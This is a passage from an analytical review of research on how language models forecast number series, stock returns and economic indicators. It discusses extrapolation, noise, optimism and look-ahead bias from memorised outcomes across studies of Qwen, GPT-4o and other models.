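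The evidence so far does not suggest that step-by-step reasoning reduces these biases, though little of it concerns number series. Reasoning should help in principle, because a model that writes out its working could calculate the average of the 40 past values and start from there, an effort that people seem to avoid. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, with similar models that answer directly. On 30 questions about cognitive biases, the reasoning model was not less biased in any of four families. Reasoning models were slightly more biased on average, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the models' errors ran opposite to the usual human ones. The exception was anchoring, the bias closest to relying too much on the latest value.

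Zhang and colleagues used no reasoning models, but they tried adding an instruction to explain the reasoning first. In the demand experiment, this made Llama 3.3 70B's answers less like people's. It is unclear whether the answers got better or worse, because the study aimed to imitate people and so measured the distance from human answers rather than from correct ones.

### What is known about newer models

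Bini and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced several times. In that study, larger models forecast better, which gives some reason to expect that the leading models of late 2026 would do well on the same charts. They would still need to be tested, particularly because the large models' success did not extend to longer horizons.

More recent studies ask related questions. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed fifteen models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in a simulated market. Six copies of a model forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves help to set the price:

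price = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

If all six copies predict 100, the price is about 98, and their optimism looks justified.

The most advanced models settled on a price near 60. Some others produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues defined as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Bubbles did not simply become rarer as ability increased, since some of the weakest models formed none either. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), an earlier study with a similar market, found that most of its models forecast prices more accurately than human traders.

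Advanced models also began to follow trends when Saxena and colleagues put them in a market with models that already did. This is not necessarily a bias, because the models were rewarded for predicting the actual price, and a forecast of 60 will be wrong for as long as other traders push the price up. The market is a realistic test, but it is less clean than a fixed series because the best forecast depends on what the other traders do.

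*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes tests of still newer systems on simulated stock returns. The agents received eight possible predictors. At most one was useful, and any useful one explained no more than 1% of the variation in returns. The agents had to find out whether returns were predictable, so the study does not measure how far they extend a trend. It does show that an agent able to analyse simulated data may find an unintended shortcut, even though such data rule out memorised outcomes. In one version, the returns came from a limited pool of numbers, and some of the agents' forecasting models found repeated sequences and used them to predict the next return.

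Outside finance, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models searching for good candidates in a biochemical problem revised their beliefs more after new results than a rational agent would. Models that reasoned before answering and more elaborate agent programs did about equally well, and no set-up matched the best statistical model on average. The researchers had another language model estimate the models' beliefs at each step from their written reasoning. They counted beliefs that moved too much and tended to reverse as overreaction. Errors in the estimates would produce the same pattern, because a belief estimated too high at one step will usually seem to fall at the next. The measure that Gao and colleagues used for Qwen has a very similar weakness.

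### How noise imitates overreaction

Noise in this context means variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the information they should reflect. Imagine a forecaster who knows ρ exactly and has no tendency to extrapolate, but whose forecasts are a little erratic. With μ = 0, the forecast of the next value is

ρx(t) + u

and the forecast that the same person made of that value one period earlier was

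ρ²x(t−1) + v

Here u and v are noise. They average zero and are independent of each other and of the series.

The next value will be ρx(t) plus a new shock, so the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) is the new shock minus u. Since ρx(t) − ρ²x(t−1) is just ρ times the latest shock, the revision equals ρ times the latest shock, plus u, minus v. The error and the revision have only u in common, and it enters them with opposite signs. The coefficient from regressing errors on revisions is therefore

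b = −Var(u)/[ρ²σ² + Var(u) + Var(v)]

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. Any noise at all in the current forecast makes b negative.

When ρ = 0, the first term in the denominator disappears, so b is exactly −1/2 if the two forecasts are equally noisy, however large the noise. A forecaster whose answers vary by a tenth of a point has the same coefficient as one whose answers vary by 20 points. In practice, the steadier forecaster's coefficient would be hard to estimate, because they would hardly revise their forecasts. Afrouzi and colleagues warned about this in their working paper, and preferred perceived persistence partly for that reason.

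As ρ rises, genuine news accounts for more of each revision, and b moves towards zero. A forecaster whose only fault is noise will therefore appear to overreact most when the series is least persistent. Gao and colleagues took this same pattern as a sign of resemblance to people.

Noise matters in human forecasts too. *Quantifying noise in survey expectations* (Juodis and Kučinskas, 2023) estimates that it makes up 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' average squared error, about as much as bias does. *Noise in Expectations* (de Silva and Thesmar, 2024) finds that stock analysts' forecasts become noisier at longer horizons, and that the added noise alone can reverse the sign of the coefficient, whether or not the analysts overreact.

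Noise that is unrelated to the current value makes the estimate of perceived persistence less precise but leaves it at ρ on average. If a model misreads a chart by a few points at random, its error-on-revision coefficient will turn negative, even though its perceived persistence will still be right on average.

### Reading the Qwen result

A language model could easily be this noisy. Its basic training is to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible next number may differ from the best forecast. If ρ is 0 and the shocks have a standard deviation of 20, the best forecast is always 0, but 17 or −25 would also be plausible. Suppose a model uses the true ρ but answers with a random plausible value instead of the average of all plausible values. Its one-period forecasts then have noise with variance σ². Its two-period forecasts have noise with variance σ²(1 + ρ²), because the shocks from both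 periods contribute. The formula then gives b = −1/(2 + 2ρ²).

The table compares this with Qwen's coefficients and with those of a pure extrapolator that always repeats the latest value, for which b = −(1 − ρ)/2.

| True persistence | Qwen3-32B | Plausible values, correct ρ | Latest value repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.46 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.30 |
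| 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.26 | −0.25 | 0 |

The model that uses the true ρ and merely answers with plausible values comes within 0.07 of Qwen's coefficient in every row, with nothing adjusted to fit Qwen's results. The extrapolator fits about as well in the top three rows but badly in the others.

The spread of Qwen's forecasts supports the same conclusion, though it cannot confirm it. At ρ = 0, a rational forecaster would predict 0 every time, but Gao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 18.89 for Qwen's one-period forecasts and 21.22 for its two-period forecasts. If the two sets of forecasts are unrelated to each other, those figures alone imply a coefficient of about −0.44, almost exactly what they found. The calculation works whether the forecasts are random numbers or copies of the latest value, since at ρ = 0 neither is related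 to the outcome. At higher values of ρ, Qwen's forecasts also vary about as much as the series itself, as they would if Qwen were either producing random numbers or copying the latest value.

Setting the temperature to zero, as Gao and colleagues did, does not rule out this kind of noise. The model then gives the same or nearly the same answer to the same prompt, but every round has a different prompt. If a slightly different list of numbers changes the answer from 17 to −25, the forecasts are noisy even though each one is repeatable.

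Qwen may still be extrapolating. At ρ = 1, a forecaster who adds half of the latest change to the latest value for the next period, and a further quarter of that change for the period after, would have a coefficient of about −0.27. This over-extrapolation would match Qwen's figure as well as noise does. The same rule could not explain the results at ρ = 0, where it would produce forecasts with a standard deviation of about 32, but a model might use different rules for different series. A mixture of noise and extrapolation is also quite possible.

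The experiment does establish that Qwen's forecasts move far too much. At ρ = 0, even a perfect forecaster would have an average squared error of 400 because the shocks are unpredictable, and the needless variation in Qwen's forecasts adds about 357. This is a serious fault for someone who relies on a single forecast, whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Averaging the answers to several differently worded prompts would remove much of the noise but would not change the extrapolation.

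Regressing the forecasts that Gao and colleagues collected on the current value at ρ = 0 could largely settle the question. The slope would be near 0 if the forecasts are mostly noise, and near 1 if the model is repeating the latest value. A similar regression has already been run on the same model's stock forecasts. It gave a large positive weight on the previous month's return, which noise alone would not produce.

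## Forecasts of stock returns

The stock regression on Qwen follows a design that Chen and colleagues had already used on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the tests on artificial series, their study (December 2025 version) includes real investors' forecasts of the same stocks in the same weeks. But nobody knows the exact rule behind stock returns, so judging whether GPT-4o's forecasts are biased depends partly on what a sensible forecaster would have predicted.

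### Ranking ten stocks

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o make forecasts for 1,283 past Forcerank contests from 2016 and 2017. For each contest, they gave the model the weekly returns of ten stocks over the previous 12 weeks and asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week. The prompt described the numbers as weekly stock returns but gave no names or dates. In a second version, the model received price charts of the same stocks instead of numbers.

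The table gives the change in a stock's score, out of ten, associated with a return 10 percentage points higher in a particular week. The last column gives the change in the stock's actual return the following week, in percentage points.

| Week of the higher return | People's score | GPT-4o's score, from numbers | GPT-4o's score, from charts | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +1.26 | +3.88 | +0.63 | +0.12 |
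| 1 week earlier | +0.23 | +0.29 | +0.50 | −0.31 |
| 2 weeks earlier | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.37 | −0.39 |
| 3 weeks earlier | +0.26 | +0.09 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 4 weeks earlier | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.08 |
| 5 weeks earlier | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| 6 weeks earlier | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.25 | +0.53 |

When GPT-4o worked from numbers, the latest week had about 13 times the weight of the week before. Chen and colleagues put the ratio for people at three, though the coefficients in their own table imply about five and a half. (Da and colleagues estimated a slower decay for people from much the same contests.)

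The result is stronger when stocks are ranked by return, because GPT-4o's forecasts largely repeated the previous week's ranking. A stock ranked one place higher that week was ranked 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast, and past ranks explained 84% of the variation in its forecasts. The figure comparable to 0.91 was 0.30 for people's forecasts and −0.02 for actual returns, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

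The correlation between GPT-4o's rankings and people's was 0.28. This may show only that both favoured last week's winners, though Chen and colleagues take it as a sign of considerable common ground. If last week's order were all they shared, the correlation should be about 0.91 × 0.30, or 0.27. The regression on ranks also supports this reading, since people's choices do not help explain GPT-4o's once past ranks are included.

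Memorised prices are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's extrapolation, because the effect was similar before and after the end of the model's training data. Chen and colleagues compared the two periods using new contests created from stocks in 11 industries. A 10-point lead in the latest week raised a stock's score by 2.3 points in the earlier period and 2.6 points in the later one.

They also gave GPT-4o the same numbers falsely labelled as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. The weight on the latest figure hardly changed, from 3.88 to 3.95 points. When they added real information on each company's size, trading and accounts, the weight was about 3.7. The model seems to have treated a series of financial figures in the same general way, whatever they measured.

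### Gains, losses and charts

In these data, people responded more strongly to losses than to gains even in the latest week, when a 10-point loss lowered a stock's score by 1.7 points and a 10-point gain raised it by about 1. GPT-4o responded more strongly to gains, with a change of 4.1 points for a gain and 3.6 for a loss. The difference widened to 3.9 against 2.6 when Chen and colleagues supplied 24 weeks of returns instead of 12.

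Older losses are an exception. Gains from the ten weeks before the latest two had no statistically reliable effect on GPT-4o's ranking, but losses from six of those weeks did. Losses have a similar lasting effect on human forecasts, although in GPT-4o this effect is small compared with that of the latest week.

Showing the model price charts changed its behaviour more than any other variation. The latest week's weight fell by more than four-fifths, and earlier weeks counted for nearly as much as the latest one. Some of the fall may have occurred because the model misread the charts, which would make its rankings partly random and weaken every weight. But misreading alone would not obviously even out the weights. They more likely evened out because the most prominent feature of a price chart is its overall slope, to which every week contributes.

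The type of chart also affected the level of GPT-4o's forecasts, but in the opposite direction to people's. In an experiment by Markus Glaser, Zwetelina Iliewa and Martin Weber (2019), people expected lower returns after seeing past returns as bars than after seeing past prices as a line. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 stock histories. GPT-4o's forecasts for the next month were 1.76 percentage points higher with return bars than with price lines. Its forecasts with price lines were below the historical average, so the model's optimism depended on the type of chart. Asking for a price rather than a return made little difference to GPT-4o's forecasts, though it did to people's.

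### The market as a whole

Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4o twelve monthly returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and asked whether the market would rise, stay level or fall over the next six months. They did this for 438 months from 1987 to 2024 and compared the answers with a survey of members of the American Association of Individual Investors.

Both GPT-4o's and the investors' forecasts were more bullish after good months, and the latest month had the most weight. GPT-4o's weight on that month was more than six times the investors', but this exaggerates the difference because a survey average of many people who disagree moves within a narrower range than one model's answers. After an adjustment for the range, GPT-4o reacted about 1.6 times as strongly. Older returns also affected its forecasts more. The oldest of the 12 months still had almost a quarter of the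 latest month's weight, while the investors' weights were indistinguishable from zero beyond the four most recent months.

Other models behaved similarly. The correlation with GPT-4o's market forecasts was 0.74 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models put somewhat more weight on the latest month than GPT-4o did. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave that month almost the same weight as GPT-4o did. Chen and colleagues did not test these models in the stock-ranking contests.

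A further test replaced the real market returns with simulated ones whose persistence (ρ) ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. When ρ is negative, a good month tends to be followed by a bad one. If the latest month's return was one point above average, the forecast for the total return over the next six months should rise by about 4.2 points at ρ = 0.9, stay the same at ρ = 0, and fall by about 0.2 points at ρ = −0.9. GPT-4o's weight on the latest month changed little across these three cases, at 6.6, 6.4 and 5.9 respectively. These weights are meaningful only relative to one another.

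The gap between the model's response and the right one grows as persistence falls, which Chen and colleagues call human-like. But the gap would grow for any forecaster who ignores persistence. People do take some account of it, since their perceived persistence rose with the true value in the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues. GPT-4o's nearly constant response looks more like the fixed rules of older theories, which fit people badly. Twelve values are few for judging persistence, but enough to distinguish a series that zigzags from one that drifts.

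When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts, the most common justification was that a run of recent positive returns suggested upward momentum. These explanations are consistent with the regression results, although a model's explanation may not describe how it produced its answer.

### Optimism and missing upside

GPT-4o's forecasts for individual stocks were too high on average, as well as too dependent on recent returns. Its mean forecast for the 500 stock histories was 2.0%, above both the historical average and the actual return. The evidence is statistically strong for the gap with the historical average and weaker for the gap with actual returns, because returns in a single month are noisy. An earlier test with many more cases confirmed that the forecasts exceeded actual returns.

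Fewer than 1% of the model's forecasts were for a loss, and it was most optimistic about stocks with poor records. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave a mean answer of 4.11%, which would multiply an investor's money more than a hundredfold if it compounded steadily. Such a high answer suggests some confusion about the question as well as optimism.

Of all returns, 19% were above GPT-4o's 80% range and 11% were below it. GPT-4o's low estimate averaged −10.8%, close to the −10.7% that past returns implied, but its high estimate averaged only 10.3%, compared with an implied 14.1%. Its range was nearly symmetrical, whereas individual stocks occasionally have very large gains, so their returns extend further on the upside.

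GPT-4o was much less overconfident than the finance chiefs, and its overconfidence may be even milder than the 500-case sample suggests. A September 2024 draft by Chen and colleagues used 10,000 cases, and GPT-4o was hardly overconfident in that sample. Its ranges contained 77% of outcomes, compared with 69% in the smaller sample. Ranges based on past returns alone would have contained 79%. Chen and colleagues say they cut the sample so they could run more variations of the test. The smaller sample covers only 50 different months, and stocks tend to rise and fall together within a month, so it holds less information than 500 separate cases would.

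### What should a forecaster have known?

Chen and colleagues judge GPT-4o's rankings against the tendency of weekly returns to reverse, which finance researchers have documented since 1990. The reversal is less consistent in their own data. The latest week's return had no reliable effect on the next week's. Returns from two to four weeks earlier tended to reverse, while those from five and six weeks earlier tended to continue in the same direction. All 12 weeks together explained about 1% of the variation in the next week's return.

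So the right weight on the latest week's return was about zero, and a forecaster who didn't know about reversals would have lost little accuracy by ignoring all past returns. GPT-4o appears to have mistakenly treated the latest week's return as highly informative.

GPT-4o did not apply relevant knowledge it had, even though the prompt identified the otherwise anonymous numbers in the grid as weekly stock returns. When asked, the model can summarise the research on reversals and list extrapolation among investors' common errors.

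A better defence is that the contest required a ranking. Someone who believes that all ten stocks have the same prospects must still put them in some order, and last week's order is as good as any other. A ranking also doesn't show how large a difference the forecaster expects. Someone who expects last week's winner to lead by 5 points will submit the same list as someone who expects it to lead by 0.01. GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 73% in its rankings, which is evidence that it wasn't just breaking ties, but that number is hard to take literally because ten stocks can finish in more than 3.6 million different orders.

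The rankings' later performance fits this defence fairly well. After allowing for company characteristics, Chen and colleagues found that the stock GPT-4o ranked first earned about 0.04% a day less than the one it ranked last, a difference that could easily be chance. With 24 weeks of data, the gap was about 0.07% a day and only just statistically significant. The paper's description, "negatively associated with future performance", is therefore supported only by the 24-week version of the test.

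Gao and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment on Qwen3-32B by asking for a percentage return on each stock. In their test on S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024, the model's forecasts gave a weight of 0.39 to the latest month's return, 0.11 to the month before, and about 0.04 to the month before that. A forecaster who thought returns were unpredictable would have given all three a weight of zero. This is the clearest evidence of extrapolation in stock forecasts, though it comes from one mid-sized model.

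When Gao and colleagues trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, its weight on the latest month became negative. A single list of 12 returns does not reveal that returns tend to reverse, but the model evidently learned this from thousands of such lists, each with its outcome. *StockGPT* (2024) describes a network of the same general type as a language model, trained only on daily American stock returns from 1926 to 2000, so any reversal it learned would have to come from the numbers. An ordinary language model has instead learned about markets mostly from what people write about them.

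### Does momentum excuse the model?

Evidence supports some trend-following in stocks. In 1993 the finance scholars Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported that stocks with high returns over the past three to 12 months tended to keep outperforming for the next three to 12. Extrapolation by other investors could produce this pattern. In the simulated market of *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), traders who extrapolate push the price too high after good news. Returns should then continue over one to six months, when following the trend would be sensible, and reverse over 12 to 24.

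Momentum does not justify the forecasts described here, because they put the most weight on the latest month. Researchers who measure momentum usually leave that month out, since returns tend to reverse from one month to the next. A forecaster who knew about both effects would give the latest month a negative weight and some of the older months small positive ones. Qwen gave the latest month a weight of 0.39, and only its weights on the older months, roughly 0.03 each, might reflect a belief in momentum. The data that Gao and colleagues used for training did not show momentum either, since the retrained model's weights were negative for all 12 months.

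Extrapolation is less clearly a mistake for the whole market. In the data used by Chen and colleagues, no month's return in the past 12 months reliably predicted the market's return over the next six, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out modest continuation. GPT-4o answered "up", "level" or "down", so it is unclear whether it expected a modest continuation or a large one.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, removed uncertainty about value by having 20 copies of a model trade a share whose dividends made it worth 14 throughout. The copies also forecast the share's price. Across the 14 models tested, forecasts rose after recent price increases, and the latest returns affected them most.

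Their markets differed, however. With DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, the price stayed almost exactly at 14, but with GPT-4o mini or the older Llama 3.1 70B, it was typically about 10 away from 14. If all these models had learned a habit from the same kinds of text, it would have to be strong in some and nearly harmless in others to explain this difference.

Ouyang and Sui also report that extrapolation becomes much stronger at longer horizons, but the effect per period fell by about half. The weight on the latest return was 0.12 for the current period's price and 0.61 for the price ten periods later, and the longer forecast covers 11 periods of price changes instead of one. The positive weight at the longer horizon is more telling, because a price that has risen above 14 should eventually come back down. It is still not conclusive, because Ouyang and Sui, like Saxena and colleagues, rewarded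 agents for predicting the market price.

Models appear to prefer contrarian investing to trend-following when the choice is described in words. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gave six models conflicting arguments about whether to buy a stock, one based on momentum and the other on the contrarian view that recent moves will reverse. All six favoured the contrarian argument more often, and the preference was statistically significant in four, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A model might therefore agree with a warning against chasing trends but still extend the trend when forecasting from a table of returns.

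### Forecasts from company news

Models do considerably better when given news. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 headlines about companies, published after its training data ended, and asked whether each was good or bad for the share price. They then simulated buying the stocks with good news and short selling those with bad news. Short selling profits when the price falls.

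Before trading costs, this strategy earned an average of 0.38% a day. Its annualized Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility, was 3.28, and investors usually consider anything above 1 good. With GPT-3.5 the ratio was 1.79, and with the much older GPT-2 the strategy lost money. About three-quarters of GPT-4's gains came from bad news, and prediction worked best for small companies, whose shares cost more to trade. If each trade cost 0.1%, opening and closing both sides of the portfolio every day would cost 0.4%, more than the average gain.

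GPT-4 still misread some kinds of news. It tended to treat a company's issue of convertible notes (debt that holders can exchange for shares) as good news, although the shares usually fell afterward. Its overall success nevertheless shows that it could judge what most headlines meant for a company.

This success is compatible with extrapolation from past returns, because a model that always expected good things to continue could predict well from fresh headlines and poorly from a table of returns. If investors take a day or more to absorb a headline, the price keeps moving in the direction of the news, so a forecaster who expects good news to lead to further gains is right. Expecting a past return to continue is wrong if the price has already adjusted to the news or has moved for no lasting reason.

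*ChatGPT and DeepSeek* (2025) applies the news approach to the whole market, using front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* from 1996 to 2022. The training data of the model it used, ChatGPT-3.5, covers much of that period, so memorized events could improve the forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test for this problem.

A model making live forecasts cannot have seen the outcomes in training. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a model search the web every trading day from April 2025 and rate each of the roughly 1,000 largest American companies from −5 to 5. Over nine months, the 20 highest-rated stocks gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. They earned 0.184% a day more than expected after adjustment for momentum and five other standard factors, so the model was not simply picking recent winners.

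The lowest-rated stocks did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that bad news is harder to interpret online, because companies soften it and social media is full of encouragement to buy after a price drop. This is hard to reconcile with Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding that bad news was more profitable to trade on than good news. The results may differ because of the companies studied, since large companies attract more coverage and more traders who act on it quickly. Nine months is also a short time to judge any stock-picking method.

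### Models of 2026

The newest live evidence shows optimism more clearly than extrapolation. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 American stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying it 97.0% of the time. The figure was still 95.6% when the market had fallen over the previous 20 or so trading days.

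A model that extrapolated strongly should have become much more pessimistic after a fall, but these models did not, at least in the cases counted. Zhang excluded Hold recommendations, though, so a switch from Buy to Hold in a falling market would have been left out of the figures instead of lowering the share of Buys. The models could also read about the companies, and a single investor had chosen which stocks to follow.

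Even so, asking a second or third model does little to guard against optimism that all the models share. Zhang calculates that the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent forecasters, because their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Such a high correlation is almost inevitable if all three keep answering Buy, since they are then right and wrong together.

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026) tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on a simpler investment problem. The models' probability estimates were close to those of a rational forecaster, but irrelevant cues still changed the investments they recommended. A newer model could therefore pass a forecasting test and still give biased advice.

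None of these 2026 studies repeats the ranking contests on newer models. A repeat would require few resources, and it should collect forecasts of percentage returns as well as ranks, so that researchers could distinguish a strong belief in trends from an arbitrary way of ordering ten stocks.

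## Economic forecasts drawn from news, and the problem of memorised outcomes

People who answer economic surveys follow the news and rarely work from a table of returns. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 judge 38 years of news headlines and compared its expectations with those of investors and professional forecasters at the time. The comparison covers far more history than the stock-ranking contests, but most of that history came before the model's training ended, so the model may have known what happened next.

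### Thirty-eight years of headlines

Bybee drew 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles at random from each month between 1984 and 2021, gave GPT-3.5 each headline, and asked whether the news would increase or decrease the S&P 500, with "uncertain" as a third option. Bybee asked the same question about 13 economic series, such as consumer prices and housing starts. Given a 1989 headline about American access to Japan's mobile phone market, for example, the model predicted higher share prices, lower unemployment and lower consumer prices.

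The answers for each period were then combined into one number:

balance = (increases − decreases)/(increases + decreases)

If 40 headlines point to an increase, 60 to a decrease and 200 to neither, the balance is −0.2. The balance excludes uncertain answers, although they made up 58% of the answers about the S&P 500 and 92% of those about housing starts.

The balance has no natural units, so it can show whether the model's expectations rose and fell with people's, but not whether they were too high. GPT-3.5 predicted a decrease in the S&P 500 for 27% of headlines and an increase for 15%, although the index rose more than twentyfold over the period. GPT-4o's forecasts from past returns tended to be optimistic. A model's optimism may therefore depend on the kind of evidence it receives.

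### The match with investors

GPT-3.5's stock market expectations, averaged over three months, had a correlation of 0.59 with the survey of chief financial officers and 0.35 with the monthly survey of individual investors. The mean of the two, 0.47, is close to the correlation Greenwood and Shleifer found between human surveys.

The model's expectations also shared the investors' faults. Their correlation with the market's return over the previous year was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for individual investors. In the shorter period covered by the finance chiefs, neither the model's correlation nor the finance chiefs' was distinguishable from zero. The model's expectations tended to be high when dividends and interest rates pointed to low returns, and lower returns tended to follow.

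However, GPT-3.5 was given one headline at a time, not a price history. Newspapers probably print more good news after a good year for shares, so even a model that judged every story sensibly would produce a higher balance. The trend-following could therefore come from the headlines or from the model, and Bybee raises both possibilities.

Chaudhry (2025), discussing a later version of the paper, adds that the model may be extrapolating from profit growth rather than past returns, because high returns usually coincide with fast profit growth. Chaudhry suggests testing this with headlines that describe high returns and weak profits, or the reverse. Celebrity gossip could serve as a further test, since a model that has to answer "up" or "down" after an irrelevant headline gives its default forecast.

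### The match with professional forecasters

For the economic series, Bybee compared GPT-3.5's balance with changes in the average forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The overall correlation was 0.26, and the link was statistically significant for every series except two measures of government spending. The professionals' average forecasts are known to underreact to news, and Bybee reports that the model's expectations do too.

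Investors tend to overreact to news about shares, while the average professional forecast tends to underreact to news about the economy. A model that showed both patterns with the same prompt and newspaper would be better evidence of human likeness than a model that showed only one, because a general tendency to overreact or underreact could not explain both.

The match on economic variables is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-3.5 produced a balance rather than a forecast of growth or inflation and so has no forecast errors of its own. Bybee instead correlated the professionals' errors with the model's balance and got 0.14, close to the 0.12 between the professionals' errors and their own revisions. The positive sign means that outcomes tended to exceed the professionals' forecasts after news that the model rated as pointing upwards.

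Suppose some good news justifies raising a growth forecast by 1 point, and the professionals raise theirs by 0.6. Growth will beat their forecast by 0.4 on average, and anyone who correctly recognises the news as good will seem to predict the error. The correlation is evidence that professionals underreact to news that GPT-3.5 could interpret. It does not show that GPT-3.5 underreacts, because a rational reader of the same headlines would have produced the same correlation.

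### Simulated forecasters and consumers

A later version of the study, *The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023), extended the generated expectations to 120 years. Other economists have asked a model to play individual members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, hoping it can use the information in past human forecasts without repeating the forecasters' errors. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) lists one such simulation among the studies that measure accuracy over periods covered by the model's training data, so the simulation's accuracy could come from memory.

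The same difficulty affects *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), in which models play macroeconomists in January 2021, shortly before inflation surged. One character remembers the oil embargo of 1973 and the inflation that followed. The prompt includes the data available that month and the line "You know nothing about what happens after January 2021." But a recent model was almost certainly trained on text about the surge. If the character who remembers 1973 warns of inflation, the warning might come from the lessons of the 1970s or from articles written in 2022.

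Language models simulating consumers make some of the same errors as people. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, found that GPT was especially sensitive to food prices, as people are, though it lacked a consistent model of inflation. Zarifhonarvar (2025), in *Generating Inflation Expectations with Large Language Models*, found that some models overpredict inflation, as American consumers do. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) reproduced the effects of a survey experiment on inflation expectations at a thousandth of the cost, then extended the survey from 10 rounds since 2018 to more than 50 going back to 1990. The method is most useful for these added rounds, but they have no human answers to check against, which makes it hardest to rule out that the model is drawing on memorised outcomes.

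### Forecasts of the job market

Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, mostly avoided the problem by testing models on later data. They gave three models an index of American job postings in 55 sectors from 2020 to 2023 and asked them to forecast 2024 and 2025. The benchmark was a moving average, which forecasts each value as the mean of the previous three. GPT-4o mini did better than the benchmark on yearly figures, with an average squared error of 821 against 1,525, but much worse on quarterly figures, with 1,206 against 526.

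GPT-4o mini's average squared error on the quarterly figures had 30 digits when it was prompted for growth factors, such as 1.05 for a 5% rise. Errors in growth factors compound from quarter to quarter, but an error that large probably comes from answers in the wrong format rather than forecasts of explosive growth. The study reports the size of errors but not whether forecasts were too high after rises, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation.

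Osborn and colleagues also used yearly estimates of AI-related jobs. GPT-4o mini's error was lower for 2020 to 2024, which overlaps its training period, than for 2023 and 2024 alone, although forecasting five years ahead should be harder. They attribute this to leaked data, but that is probably only part of the reason, since the moving average also did better over the longer period.

### How memory gets into a forecast

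Look-ahead bias can arise even when the prompt contains no later information. For example, a researcher might ask for a forecast as of July 2020 and supply only news from that month, but use a model whose training text also includes articles from August 2020 and later. Many of those articles described the July news together with its consequences, so training the model to predict them strengthened its association between the event and the outcome. When the July headline appears in the prompt, that association raises the probability of the correct answer, which the researcher then mistakes for foresight.

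*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* gives an extreme example. On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Llama 3.3 70B received only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date of the rise, and gave a probability of 99.99% that the shares had gone up.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much economic history GPT-4o can recall. They asked the model for figures by name and date, and compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for the months after its training data ended. The table gives the average size of the errors in percentage points.

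| Series | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The later period covers only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP, but the errors in the earlier period are too small to be the result of guessing. When given about nine front-page headlines from one day's *Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o also identified the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. These results are directly relevant to Bybee's material, although GPT-3.5 was an older model and was given only one headline at a time.

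### Why an instruction to forget does not work

Many researchers tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. This instruction doesn't remove whatever the model's parameters encode about later events. To comply, the model would have to work out what it would have predicted without having read the later text, and its training gives it no reliable way to do that.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters after. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the first halves of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019. It completed 60 of them word for word, and 73 when the prompt told it to use only earlier information.

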